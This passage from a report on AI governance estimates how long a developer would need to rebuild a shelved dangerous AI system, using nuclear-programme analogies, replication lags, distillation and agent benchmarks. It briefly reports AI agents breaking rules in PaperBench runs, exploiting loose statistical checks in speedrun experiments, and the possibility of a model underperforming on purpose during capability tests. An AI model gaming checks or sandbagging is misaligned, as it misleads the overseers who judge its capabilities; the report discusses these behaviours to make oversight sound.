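The engineers can restore and check the recipe while others free the chips, so both are done after 20 days. The remaining steps on the longest chain take 72 + 11 + 40 + 7 = 130 days, so the rebuild takes 150 days. Repairing the environments takes 30 days but adds no time to the total, because the engineers finish long before the base model is ready. In the earlier example, where the company had kept its base model, the same repairs delayed every later step.

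A failed run can add weeks. If we assume a one-in-five chance that the engineers find a serious fault halfway through base training and have to start again, the rebuild would take about 186 days when that happens. Checkpoints protect against a crash, but they help less against an error that nobody notices, since every checkpoint saved after it may be faulty. OpenAI had such an error while training GPT-4.5, a large model it released in 2025. According to *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, by Weights & Biases, a company that sells tools for tracking training runs, a rare bug in a routine that adds up numbers silently corrupted results and took extensive debugging to find. A team repeating the run would already have the repaired code.

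The formula is also less reliable for post-training. A round of reinforcement learning can't end until the model finishes its attempts. If each attempt takes two hours, 500 consecutive rounds take 1,000 hours, or about 42 days. More chips allow more attempts in each round but don't shorten a two-hour attempt. Developers can save some of this time by overlapping rounds, but dividing FLOP by chip speed may still greatly underestimate how long it takes to post-train a model meant for long tasks.

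If the developer has also given up its data centre, it first has to build or rent another. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites data from the research group Epoch AI showing that the fastest completed build of a frontier data centre took around four months. The fastest planned build of a gigawatt-scale site was 12 months. If the 20 days needed to free existing chips in the example are replaced by 120 days of construction, the rebuild takes 250 days. With a full year of construction, it takes 495. Both totals assume the developer can get the chips by the time the building is ready. Renting a site that already has chips would be quicker.

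### Why a second build takes less time

A developer that kept its recipe can skip most of the data cleaning and trial runs that came before the first base run. Suppose the developer in the example spent 300 days on this work, and 100 days on post-training because several approaches failed. The base run took another 83 days and testing took 7, so the first build took 490 days in total. The second build takes less than a third as long, although the base run is no faster.

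Quoted training costs leave out most of this earlier work. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* gives rough outside estimates of $200 million for GPT-4.5's base training and $2 million for its post-training, and notes that experiments cost extra.

OpenAI's experience also supports the idea that later builds are easier. Weights & Biases reports that after the engineering work for GPT-4.5, OpenAI could retrain GPT-4 with far fewer people and greater stability. This suggests that OpenAI had turned much of what its staff had learned into software, though needing fewer people doesn't necessarily mean that retraining would take less time.

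The developer can also use a different method from the original, because the rebuild is complete once a system passes the capability test. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning techniques from around September 2024 let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the base training. If the shelved system predated those techniques, the base run for its replacement might take 7 days instead of 72. The whole rebuild in the example would still take about 75 days because of the other steps. A system from 2026 already uses such techniques, so its developer can't count on the same saving.

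A second run from the same recipe will not produce the same weights. Training involves random choices, and parts of the recipe may have changed since the first run. A supplier may have withdrawn a dataset, or the old code may not run on new chips. The new model will probably have similar general abilities, but it might fail a test of a rare ability that the first model barely passed. It is therefore worth spending 10 days on the trial runs, even for a team that thinks it knows what to do.

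### What the files leave out

The second build is quick partly because the people who did the first are still there. Some of what they know is explicit, so they can write it down and copy it. The rest is tacit, which Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie define as "knowledge that has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly" (quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*). The usual example is knowing how to ride a bicycle.

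The two sociologists asked whether countries could lose the ability to make nuclear weapons. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996) reprints their 1995 study, which draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of weapons laboratories and on the histories of national programmes. The best-documented later programmes took longer than the United States had, though they should have taken much less time if a written design were enough.

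| Country | Start | First test | Years | What it had from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | Nothing |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | A diagram and detailed description from a spy |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Scientists who had worked on the American bomb |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No known design |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Soviet help with reactors and training, but little with design |

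The Soviet Union had documents but no experienced people. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, had passed on the design of the plutonium bomb. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, asked for 70 people to copy it but needed many times that number. He later said his team had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. Much of the difficulty was engineering, such as casting large, uniform pieces of explosive.

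Britain had experienced people but few documents. Its scientists had to leave their written records at Los Alamos, so they compiled a manual from memory, with the help of Fuchs, who had secretly kept some papers. They knew what the finished bomb should look like, but not how to do every step of making it. None of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium wouldn't corrode. The explosive blocks shrank unevenly as they cooled, and in the end the team filled the gaps with adhesive tape. In 1944 planners had expected a research establishment of fewer than 400 people, but by the start of 1952 the programme employed over 5,000, not counting industrial workers.

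These dates don't show how much of the time went into recovering tacit knowledge. Each country in the table also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, and MacKenzie points out that nobody knows how long the design work alone would have taken. Britain had fewer resources than the United States, and other parts of its government were slow to release skilled staff. MacKenzie therefore rejects any conclusion like "it takes x months or years to design a nuclear weapon". The record supports only the claim that a good description did not make the task trivial.

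Later programmes did benefit from knowing that a bomb was possible. The Soviet team could concentrate on plutonium at first, whereas the Americans had pursued two materials at once. Hydrogen bombs, which use an atomic bomb to set off a second, much larger explosion, also spread more easily. Three of the four countries that followed the United States moved from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb faster than it had. Tacit knowledge may therefore delay a newcomer's first success more than its later ones.

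The Soviet case is closest to that of a newcomer with a stolen AI recipe, but the comparison is imperfect because many of the bomb makers' difficulties involved handling physical materials. Much of an AI recipe is code, which runs the same way whoever starts it. The unwritten part is more likely to be judgement, such as knowing whether a sudden rise in the loss will pass or whether to return to an earlier checkpoint. An experienced engineer may also know which grader the model has learned to exploit. A newcomer can learn these things, but will learn some of them only through failed runs.

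Developers still need such judgement after they buy the equipment. Iraq bought furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras for its nuclear programme from Western companies and obtained relevant computer programs, but it still had no working weapon by 1991, about fifteen years after the programme began. Inspectors identified a shortage of skilled staff as the programme's main weakness, though Israel had also set it back by bombing its reactor in 1981. A company that rents a data centre and installs standard training software might also lack skilled staff, though it would find them more easily because many AI engineers practise these skills at other companies.

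A team with good documents and good people can also fail if it tries to improve the design as it goes. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, had access to Los Alamos's records and the country's nuclear material. It used a new kind of core in its first two tests, in 1953, hoping to make smaller bombs. Both tests failed, and the first explosion was too weak to bring down the tower holding the bomb. Livermore had its first success in March 1955, two and a half years after it opened. A developer in a hurry to restore a model would do better to leave improvements for later.

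Dispersing an AI team would matter most if the system depended on methods that no other company uses. In the example, if new staff need 150 days to join and learn the recipe through small runs, the rebuild takes 280 days instead of 150. The total stays at 280 even if the company also has to build a data centre in 120 days, provided that the newcomers can rent enough chips for practice. Removing both the people and the chips therefore adds much less than the sum of the two delays.

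Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats disarmament as dismantling a whole system of materials, skills and institutions, with the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of that process. By that standard, a developer that deletes only the weights has made its decision to shelve the system expensive to reverse, but far from irreversible.

### Fogbank

With Fogbank, an organisation had to recover a method it had once used successfully. Fogbank is a classified material in some American nuclear warheads. The United States made it in the 1980s, stopped in the early 1990s and later dismantled the plant, except for a small pilot facility. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried on submarines, and needed more Fogbank.

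GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the investigative arm of the US Congress, reports that the nuclear weapons agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew how to make Fogbank had left. The agency recognised this as one of the programme's greatest risks. It planned to finish a new plant two years early to allow time for relearning, practise in the pilot facility during construction, and look into a substitute material.

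None of the precautions went as planned. The agency dropped the substitute in 2000 because it had made Fogbank before and was confident that it could do so again. After 2003, it moved the pilot facility's money to other warheads, which interrupted work there. The new plant, due in March 2005, opened about a year late after a dispute over safety rules. In March 2007, the agency found problems in the final batches, and an emergency effort failed to solve them in time. The first refurbished warhead arrived in September 2008, a year late. The trouble cost $69 million, including $23 million for the substitute the agency had dropped.

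In a reply reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency denies that it had forgotten the recipe. It attributes the difficulties to the closure of the old plant and the retirement of experienced staff. Both sides therefore agree that the people and the plant were gone, which is the information needed to estimate the delay. The agency also says that the new material is at least as good as the old, and that it had been producing the material successfully since spring 2008.

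The two years planned for relearning turned out to be a fairly accurate estimate. The new plant opened around spring 2006 and the agency had usable material around spring 2008, though it had practised in the pilot facility before that. The programme was late because of construction, budgets and a disagreement over rules, and GAO found that the plant's late start corresponded almost exactly to the delay of the whole programme. A rebuild estimate for AI could be wrong in the same way if it covered the training run carefully but assumed that the chips, permissions and staff would be ready on the first day.

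Part of the technical problem was an impurity in the material. According to a Los Alamos account cited in *Curating the Stockpile*, by the anti-nuclear-weapons group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, the original makers had relied on the impurity without knowing it. An AI developer could depend on a similar accident, such as a batch of web pages that a newer filter would remove as rubbish, and nobody would have recorded it as part of the recipe. An exact copy of the old dataset protects against this better than instructions for collecting the data again.

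The agency's own records include a lesson from an earlier warhead that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong. The agency did manage to make Fogbank again, but it took longer than planned. The knowledge was also lost slowly, over the more than ten years between the end of production and the opening of the new plant. An AI team that stops for a few months will remember far more.

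### What replications by outsiders show

Other developers often match a leading AI system without its weights or its recipe. The replication lag is the time between the leading system's release and the release of a system that matches it. This lag is easy to observe, so it is tempting to use it in place of the rebuild time.

GPT-3 shows how much the two can differ. OpenAI described the 175-billion-weight model in May 2020, and Meta released a model of the same size, OPT-175B, in May 2022, a lag of 24 months. Training took Meta about two months on 992 chips, including at least 35 manual restarts after hardware failures. BLOOM, which an international group of researchers released in July 2022, was slightly larger and took about three and a half months on 384 chips. Most of the two years had passed before either group began its main run, while they decided to build such a model, found the chips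 and learned how to do it. If OpenAI had deleted GPT-3 in 2020, it would have needed much less than two years to retrain it.

Lags have since become much shorter. In 2026 Epoch AI put the best models with published weights about four months behind the best closed ones. Finke uses around seven months for the gap between American and Chinese models. The two figures cover different groups of models, so they don't conflict.

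A lag can also understate how long a system took to build, because it leaves out any work done before the leader's release. Suppose an outsider begins work in January, the leader releases its system in May, and the outsider matches it in September. The lag is four months, but the outsider needed eight months of work. Rebuild time is counted from the decision to restore the system. The tests used to measure lags also usually measure general ability, and an open model might match a closed one on mathematics and programming but still be worse at breaking into networks.

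The lag before an open model matches the shelved system may still set a rough upper limit on the rebuild time. If an open model passes the same capability test four months after the shelved system did, the developer can download it instead of rebuilding its own. In the example, that would be sooner than the 150 days of retraining. But the limit holds only if other developers keep improving their models, and it is less certain if the shelved system was never released to the public, because outsiders can't learn from its outputs.

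### Shortcuts past the base run

If no open model passes the test yet, a developer can take a somewhat weaker one and add the missing ability through post-training. In the example, repairing the environments, post-training and testing would take 30 + 40 + 7 = 77 days, about half as long as starting from the recipe. This works only if the open model is good enough to learn the ability, and a weaker base may need more post-training than the original did. An analyst can test this by giving the best open model a small part of the post-training and measuring how quickly it improves.

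Distillation can shorten the post-training too, because a base model trained on the shelved system's recorded answers doesn't have to repeat the long trial and error of reinforcement learning that first produced them. DeepSeek tried this in 2025 with about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. In one mathematics competition, distillation worked better than reinforcement learning for a model with 32 billion weights. An open model of that size trained on the examples solved 72.6% of the problems, while a base model of the same size that DeepSeek put through reinforcement learning directly solved 47%.

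The computation is small. Suppose a developer has 100 billion tokens of the shelved system's output and a surviving base model with a trillion weights. At 6 FLOP per weight per token, one pass through the text takes

6 × 10¹² × 10¹¹ = 6 × 10²³ FLOP

The 200,000 chips in the example would finish in about two hours, and 10,000 of them in less than two days. The developer also needs a capable base model and saved outputs that cover the dangerous ability. If it saved only customers' everyday requests, the logs may contain few examples of a successful attack. Long tasks are also harder to copy, because a student model that makes one mistake can end up in a situation that appears in none of the recorded attempts.

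A company that deletes its largest model may still have smaller ones that it trained on that model's answers. It could use each of them to train part of the lost ability into a new, larger model. A surviving model can be a better teacher than stored outputs, because the developer can use it to generate new examples wherever the student is weak. The new model may not recover everything, but reinforcement learning can start from a much higher level than it did the first time. An estimate for a deleted system should therefore account for any related models and logs the company has kept.

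Finally, a developer can get the capability from another company that already has it. Licensing a rival's model might take days if the rival agrees. Buying the rival takes longer, and in the United States the parties to a large merger normally have to notify the government and wait 30 days before closing. Even so, an acquisition could be faster than 150 days of retraining, and it would bring in experienced staff as well as weights. An analyst who leaves purchases out of an estimate should state this as an assumed limit on the developer's resources, because a wealthy company may prefer to pay for a model rather than wait for one.

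## Testing the estimate

The rebuild times worked out so far rest largely on guesses about how long each step takes. A developer or an inspector can check those guesses in four ways, listed from cheapest to most expensive. No developer has announced using any of them on a shelved AI system, but people have done similar things elsewhere.

| Test | What the testers record | Nearest thing already done |
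|---|---|---|
| Paper audit | Every surviving file, copy, key and expert, and the routes these leave open | GAO's audit of Fogbank, made after the trouble had begun |
| Expert estimates | Each engineer's range for every step, with reasons | Analysts' estimates of Iran's breakout time |
| Restart drill on a harmless system | The time of each step, from the order to the passed test | Partial exercises at the US nuclear test site |
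| Rebuild of a smaller or older model | The time, staff hours, chips and failed runs of a team that has only the retained material | Public speed contests and replications of research papers |

### Auditing what the developer kept

In a paper audit, a few people spend some weeks listing everything that survives of the shelved system. For each item, they note where it is, who can open it, when someone last used it, and whether the developer could get a substitute elsewhere. They then work out which ways to rebuild the system are still possible. The main benefit is that they may find one the estimate missed, such as using a forgotten checkpoint, which would cut the rebuild time from months to hours.

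Substitutes are worth checking because some methods exist only in one project's files, even when the project is public. The NanoGPT speedrun is an open contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to *how the nanogpt speedrun wr dropped by 20 in 3 months*, many of its later improvements had appeared only in the contest's code repository. A team that lost the repository could not have recovered them from research papers.

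An audit can mislead if it only confirms that files such as the training code are in the archive, because they may not work. *PaperBench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents can replicate machine-learning papers from scratch, notes that the code researchers publish with their papers is often incomplete or faulty. It also has a cheaper version that grades agents' code without running it. One model's scores on this version had a correlation of only 0.48 with its scores on the full test, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

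Old settings can also mislead. METR (2026) reports that an AI agent taking part in the speedrun discovered that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings. Human contestants had missed this for months. An auditor would have copied that setting into the inventory as part of the recipe. An audit also won't reveal undeclared copies or how much the staff remember.

### Asking the engineers

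An audit lists the steps in a rebuild but not how long each would take, so engineers estimate the times. Each engineer first works alone, giving a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile for every step. The engineers then compare their reasons and revise their estimates. Risk analysts use this method for rare events such as volcanic eruptions and reactor accidents. It is cheap, and it can cover routes that would be hard to rehearse, such as buying a rival company.

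Most people give ranges that are too narrow. The organiser can measure this by first asking about durations already on record, such as those of the developer's past training runs. Suppose an engineer gives 90% ranges for ten past runs and only five contain the true duration. If the durations follow a lognormal distribution, a range that holds half the cases must be 1.645 ÷ 0.674 = 2.4 times as wide, on the logarithmic scale, to hold 90%. If the engineer now expects a repair to take 20 to 45 days, the organiser should widen that range to 11 to 81 days.

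Correcting each person's range does not help when everyone makes the same mistake. By early 2025 the speedrun's contestants had cut the training time from 45 minutes to about 3, and a commenter on the same post about the record had the impression that progress had ended there. The time has since fallen by more than half. Engineers at one company may also have an employer who prefers a particular answer, which could bias them all in the same direction. Outside experts don't have this problem but know less about the system.

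### Restart drills and nuclear test readiness

For a restart drill, the developer stores a harmless model the way it stored the shelved one, with the same encryption and rules for keyholders. Some months later, an inspector orders a restart without warning and logs when the keyholders agree, when the chips are free, when the weights have loaded and when the model passes its test. The drill can reveal faults that a review of the paperwork would miss, such as a lost key or old software that does not run on new chips.

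A drill with a harmless model measures the time needed for technical work better than the time needed for decisions. Keyholders will readily release a harmless model but might argue for weeks about a dangerous one, so the drill may understate the restart time. It overstates the restart time if the company is unwilling to take chips from paying customers for an exercise but would do so in an emergency.

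For decades the United States has declared how long it would need to restart nuclear testing, but nobody has fully tested the claim. It stopped exploding nuclear weapons in September 1992 but kept its Nevada test site ready to resume. From the mid-1990s the government's stated aim was to be able to test within 24 to 36 months of an order. In 2002 the Energy Department's inspector general warned that even this was at risk, partly because experienced staff were leaving. The Bush administration wanted to cut the time to 18 months, and Congress set a deadline of October 2006. But its spending committees resisted, and the government went back to 24 to 36 months.

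In its plan for the 2018 fiscal year, the National Nuclear Security Administration estimated that it would need 6 to 10 months for a simple test with some of the usual rules waived, 24 to 36 months for a fully instrumented test of an existing type of weapon, and 60 months for a test to develop a new one. The site and staff were the same in each case. The longest estimate is at least six times the shortest because the test to be completed and the rules that applied were different.

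The laboratories have practiced only part of this capability. Since 1997 they have run subcritical experiments under the Nevada site, in which explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. These give crews practice in handling plutonium and recording very fast events. But for more than three decades after 1992, the laboratories did not drill a deep shaft, lower a weapon into it and detonate it, so the declared time in months remained an estimate. An AI developer could get much closer to a full rehearsal, because it can completely restart a harmless model without breaking a treaty or contaminating anything.

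### What the speed records show

The NanoGPT speedrun has produced the longest public series of timed reproductions. Contestants train a model with 124 million weights on eight H100 chips until its average loss on a set of web text falls to 3.28. In May 2024 this took 45 minutes. METR counts 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026, when the time was 86 seconds. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) described a student group's record of 81.2 seconds in May, and in June the AI group Recursive claimed 77.34 seconds, according to a post by Wang (2026).

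Most of this speed came from ideas that already existed. METR attributes a 6.7-fold gain to techniques that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries, a 3-fold gain to adaptations of earlier work, and a 1.6-fold gain to new inventions. These gains multiply to give the whole improvement. If larger models are similar, a team that has lost its recipe could find much of it in published work. But METR warns that the list of records leaves out failed attempts and that training a model this small may be very different from training a frontier one.

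The record times also omit nearly all of the work. The students tried about two dozen changes, most of which made training worse, to save 0.6 seconds. In early 2025, when the record was 3 minutes, the software took about 5 minutes to compile on its first run, which the contest did not count. Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of the rules from that time, explains that one setting saved about 3 seconds of counted time but added about 25 minutes of uncounted compilation. The organisers banned that setting. The times also depend on hardware. The students' starting code took about 80.4 seconds on their own machine, which had newer chips, compared with about 81.8 seconds for the record it came from. A nearly identical version took 85.9 seconds on rented H100s.

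GPT-2 is a larger example, and OpenAI at first held back its full version for fear of misuse. OpenAI trained it in 2019 in 168 hours on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips, for about $43,000. Willison (2026) quotes a January 2026 report from the nanochat project, whose small training program produced a model that beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests. Training took 3.04 hours on eight H100s and cost about $73. By March a better dataset had helped cut the time to 2.02 hours. A blog post by the software vendor Apidog, *train your own chatgpt*, gives an unconfirmed time of 1.65 hours.

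A developer that shelved GPT-2 in 2019 and erased everything could retrain a model of similar ability in an afternoon today, with public code and a rented machine. It could not necessarily have done so in 2019. The reproduction also matches GPT-2 only on average, so it may be worse at some tasks.

### What AI agents add

A developer in a hurry would also use AI agents for the rebuild, and researchers have timed agents replicating papers. *PaperBench* breaks 20 papers from a 2024 conference into 8,316 individually gradable requirements. For four of the papers, people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning made three attempts each and logged their hours. OpenAI's o1 model was ahead at first but hardly improved after the first hour, and the people were ahead after 24 hours. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that the best agent scored 27% and the people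 41% on a matched set of papers.

Scores have since risen. In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026), the best system scored 33.7% across all 20 papers, and an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 29.5%. But that agent's score ranged from 1.5% on one paper to 57.1% on another, so one successful replication is weak evidence that the next will succeed.

Partial success is also a poor guide to how long the whole job will take. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) tested agents on 93 tasks from several sciences. GPT-6 Astra earned an average of 59% of the available credit in about six hours, but it scored above 90% on only 13 tasks. An inspector who saw a team reach 59% in six hours and estimated another four hours for the rest would usually be wrong.

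Agents seem to do better at engineering than at finding a new approach. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, but not the methods or findings. The agents had six days and $3,000 of model use per paper, plus chips for experiments. They completed all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. The agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. A repeat on one paper with another model had a similar outcome.

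Those agents, like a newcomer, had no recipe. A team that has kept its recipe mostly has engineering left to do, so agents may shorten its rebuild much more than a newcomer's work. Two papers are weak evidence for this, and more capable models have come out since.

The computing company Prime Intellect has come closest to a rebuild with sealed inputs, using a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds. In its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents beat the human record of 2,990 steps after about 10,000 runs in two weeks, which used 14,000 chip-hours. Its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* tested 18 models in a larger experiment without internet access. The agents started from a method that needed 3,290 steps and were told only that a better one existed, when people had already reached 2,600.

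Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 closed 41% of that gap in a day and 82% in just under nine days. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol closed 36% in six days. Both models started from the same material, so the result depended heavily on which model did the work. For most models, Prime Intellect launched at least three runs and continued the most promising, so the published times are faster than a typical run's.

### A small rebuild trial

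Nobody has published a trial in which a team rebuilt a commercial model using only what its developer had kept. The following proposed design uses invented numbers and applies to the developer in the earlier example, whose full-size base run takes 72 days.

The developer picks one of its own harmless models that took a thousandth as much computation as the shelved one, or 5 × 10²³ FLOP. On 2,000 chips, the base run takes about 7 days and uses 347,000 chip-hours. This costs about $1 million at $3 per chip-hour, the rate implied by the $73 reproduction of GPT-2. The model should be unpublished and should have gone through the same kind of post-training as the shelved one. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) finds that agents have more trouble replicating newer papers and suggests this is partly because they saw less about those papers in training. Agents would have seen more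 about a famous old model, which would make the rebuild look too easy.

An independent custodian gives each team only the same kinds of items that the audit found for the shelved system. If the developer erased the checkpoints, the team gets none. People who worked on the original model may help only if they would be available in a real rebuild. Teams may use the internet and the developer's AI assistants but may not look up material about the model. The custodian has to check the logs for violations, since agents broke a similar rule in 10 of 646 *PaperBench* runs.

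When a team lacks something, it sends the custodian a request. The custodian records the request but hands over the item only after the team has gone ten days without progress, and the team's result then counts as "finished with help". The requests show what the audit missed. Extra teams could start with fewer items, to measure how much time each one saves. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* varies inputs in this way, giving agents the code from an earlier speedrun record with or without hints about the next improvement.

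The clock starts when the custodian hands over the archive and runs day and night until a model passes. Time spent waiting for chips, compiling software and repairing code all counts. The team also logs the start and end of each step, the hours people worked and every failed run.

The finishing test uses fresh tasks, held by the custodian, that are as difficult as the 400 tasks of which the original model solved 60%. The standard error of such a score is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 400) = 2.4 percentage points, so the pass mark is set at 56%, which a model as good as the original would reach about 95% of the time. A model whose true rate is 52% would pass by luck about 5% of the time, but ten attempts on fresh tasks would raise its chance of passing at least once to 43%. Teams therefore get only two official attempts, though they can practise on other tasks as often as they like.

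Agents exploit loose rules of this kind. In earlier Prime Intellect experiments, some passed the statistical check by taking advantage of the number of samples. The company then fixed the number of runs at eight, locked the checking program and required a loss slightly below 3.28.

**The teams.** Six teams work separately. Leaving out the base run, they take 24, 29, 31, 38, 44 and 60 days, although the plan allowed 25. The typical time (the geometric mean) is 36 days, or 1.44 times the plan. The range for a seventh team extends from 36 ÷ F to 36 × F, with

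F = exp(t × s × √(1 + 1/n))

Here n = 6 is the number of teams, s = 0.328 is the standard deviation of the logarithms of their times, and t = 2.015 is the value for a 90% range from six results. This gives F = 2.04 and a range of 18 to 73 days. With three teams and the same spread, F would be 3.0.

Six teams are still too few to observe the fast end directly. If a seventh team is no different from the others, it has a one-in-seven chance of being the fastest. The next team's chance would fall to 5% only with 19 teams already tested, so the 5th percentile here depends on the assumed curve.

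**Scaling up.** The developer should calculate how long the full-size base run will take from the chips it has, and use the trial only to estimate the other steps. In the earlier example, the base run takes 83 days with interruptions and the other steps on the longest chain take 67. If those other steps overrun by the same factor as in the trial, they will take 67 × 1.44 = 96 days. But a large project may overrun by more or less than a small one, and the shelved system's abilities may be harder to restore than the trial model's. Suppose the analysts allow a factor of 2 either way for size and 1.5 for the kind of ability.

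| Estimate | Middle figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, without the base run | 36 days | 18 to 73 days |
| Full size, without the base run, same overrun | 96 days | 47 to 197 days |
| Also allowing for size | 96 days | 36 to 261 days |
| Also allowing for a different kind of ability | 96 days | 33 to 282 days |
| With the base run added | 179 days | 116 to 365 days |

Without the base run, the top of the range is about 4 times the bottom for the small model and nearly 9 times for the full-size one. Including the base run adds a fixed 83 days to both ends, which narrows the range in relative terms, though the base run's length is also somewhat uncertain. The result covers only this route, so a developer who took a shorter one, such as starting from a suitable open model, would rebuild the system sooner.

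The allowance for size matters most and has the least evidence. In October 2024 the speedrun's method was about 3.5 times as fast as the 45-minute version. The organisers then applied it to a model with 1.5 billion weights, about twelve times as many, and the comparable older method cost 2.5 times as much to reach GPT-2's level. The two figures measure slightly different things, but they suggest that some of the gain disappeared at the larger size. The full system takes a thousand times as much computation as the trial. A seventh rebuild, of a model that took ten times as much computation as the first, would cost about $10 million in chip time and show whether the overrun grows.

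### Errors in the tests

If a finishing test misses an ability that the model already has, testers will keep timing the rebuild after the danger has returned and overestimate how long it takes. In *PaperBench*, o1's score rose from 13.2% to 24.4% with the same weights when the researchers stopped it from finishing early and changed its instructions. Testers should try several sets of instructions and tools at each official attempt and count the best result. A model may also underperform on purpose. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks and checking the company's research for signs that the company had taught the model to underperform.

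Developers have reasons to overstate or understate the rebuild time. A company that wants credit for giving up a dangerous system could lengthen the test by assigning weak staff or making the chips available late. It could also shorten the test by secretly letting the original engineers help, if it wants to reassure investors or impress a rival. Overstatement is more dangerous because outsiders will think they have more time than they do. An inspector can make overstatement harder by choosing the team at random from qualified staff and paying a bonus for finishing early.

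Finally, a test can make a later rebuild faster. In the earlier example of a company that had kept its base model, a drill that left the old training environments in working order would cut the next rebuild from 100 days to 90. Inspectors can limit this by having teams practise on a harmless model with separate environments, and by erasing the repaired code and notes afterwards. The staff will still remember what they learned, so inspectors should choose people who would not take part in a real rebuild, or lower the estimate after each drill.

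## Comparing the rebuild time with the time others need to respond

Whether a rebuild time of 150 days is long enough depends on what other people can do in 150 days. Their response has to take effect before the new system passes its capability test, so the condition is

rebuild time > detection time + decision time + action time

Detection time starts when the developer decides to rebuild. In the retraining example, it therefore includes the 20 days of preparation, which an inspector who watches only for large training runs will miss. The action has to work before the test because afterwards the system is finished and the developer can copy the weights, so outsiders can no longer stop the project.

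Suppose that detection takes 30 days, the decision 45 and the action 15. The total is 90 days, so a rebuild time of 150 days passes. The invented rebuild trial gave an estimate of 179 days for the same developer, with a 90% range of 116 to 365. If outsiders always needed exactly 90 days, they would almost never be late. But the response time is uncertain too, and if it ranges from 45 to 180 days, with 90 in the middle, they would be late in about 8% of cases.

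OpenAI announced one of its 2026 restarts after 4 days and another after 22, so outsiders who rely on announcements can expect similar delays, if the company announces anything. A government can act quickly when it already has the power it needs. The United States used export controls to suspend Fable 5 three days after its release. Creating new powers takes far longer. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog noted that Congress needed about eight months after Enron's collapse to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and estimated that it takes four to six years to get from the start of such a process to an enforceable rule. The rebuilds in the earlier examples all took far less time than that, so anyone who means to stop a rebuild needs the legal power beforehand.

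A developer that still has the finished weights fails the condition under almost any assumptions, since it can restart within about a day.

### Why a figure that passes today can fail next year

The time to retrain a model depends on the developer's computing power and how much compute the training needs, and both change while the model is shelved. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. A company's stock of chips may grow more slowly than its largest run, so we assume that its computing power grows fourfold in a year.

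More efficient methods reduce the computation needed to rebuild the system. If a better method reaches the same performance with a third of the computation, efficiency has tripled. Researchers disagree widely about how fast efficiency improves each year.

| Rate per year | Who holds it | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| About 3 times | Ho and colleagues (2024) | Base training of 231 language models, 2012 to 2023 |
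| About 3 times | Gundlach and colleagues (2025) | The price of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware |
| About 4 times | Dario Amodei (2025) | A personal guess |
| About 6 times | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Models' scores on many tests, placed on one scale |
| 16 to 60 times | A researcher at MIRI | The most efficient models of 2023 to 2025, including post-training |

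*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports Ho and colleagues' finding that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months. This means the requirement fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 6. Gundlach and colleagues' similar figure is weaker support than it looks, because it concerns the cost of using a model, whereas a rebuild depends on the cost of training one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Amodei's guess alongside both figures.

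*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) checks its estimate by looking for individual models that matched an earlier model with less compute. In these comparisons, the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of around 10. The paper calls this method "quite unreliable".

The highest range comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper measures how little compute later developers need to reach a level that someone has already reached, which is close to what a rebuild involves. The range may be too high, because companies increasingly tune their models to the published tests, and test questions leak into training data. Newer models also do more of their reasoning while they answer, which moves some of the compute from training to use.

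An average rate may also fit a particular year badly. If progress comes in rare jumps, a developer may gain almost nothing in one year and a great deal in the next. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale, for models of 2023 size) to the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the transformer, which modern language models use. It attributes most of the rest to a better balance between model size and amount of data. The gains were also much smaller for small models. An earlier estimate put ten years of progress at 22,000 times at large scale, but for a tiny model it could be as little as 20 times.

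Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that changing some statistical assumptions could alter an estimate nearly tenfold. It also suggests that most of the gain may come from better data. If so, a developer that rebuilds from its archived dataset would miss much of that gain unless it also uses data it has gathered since.

### The 72-day example a year later

In the retraining example, the base run took 72 days on 200,000 chips. With 4 times the compute and 3 times the efficiency,

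72 ÷ (4 × 3) = 6 days

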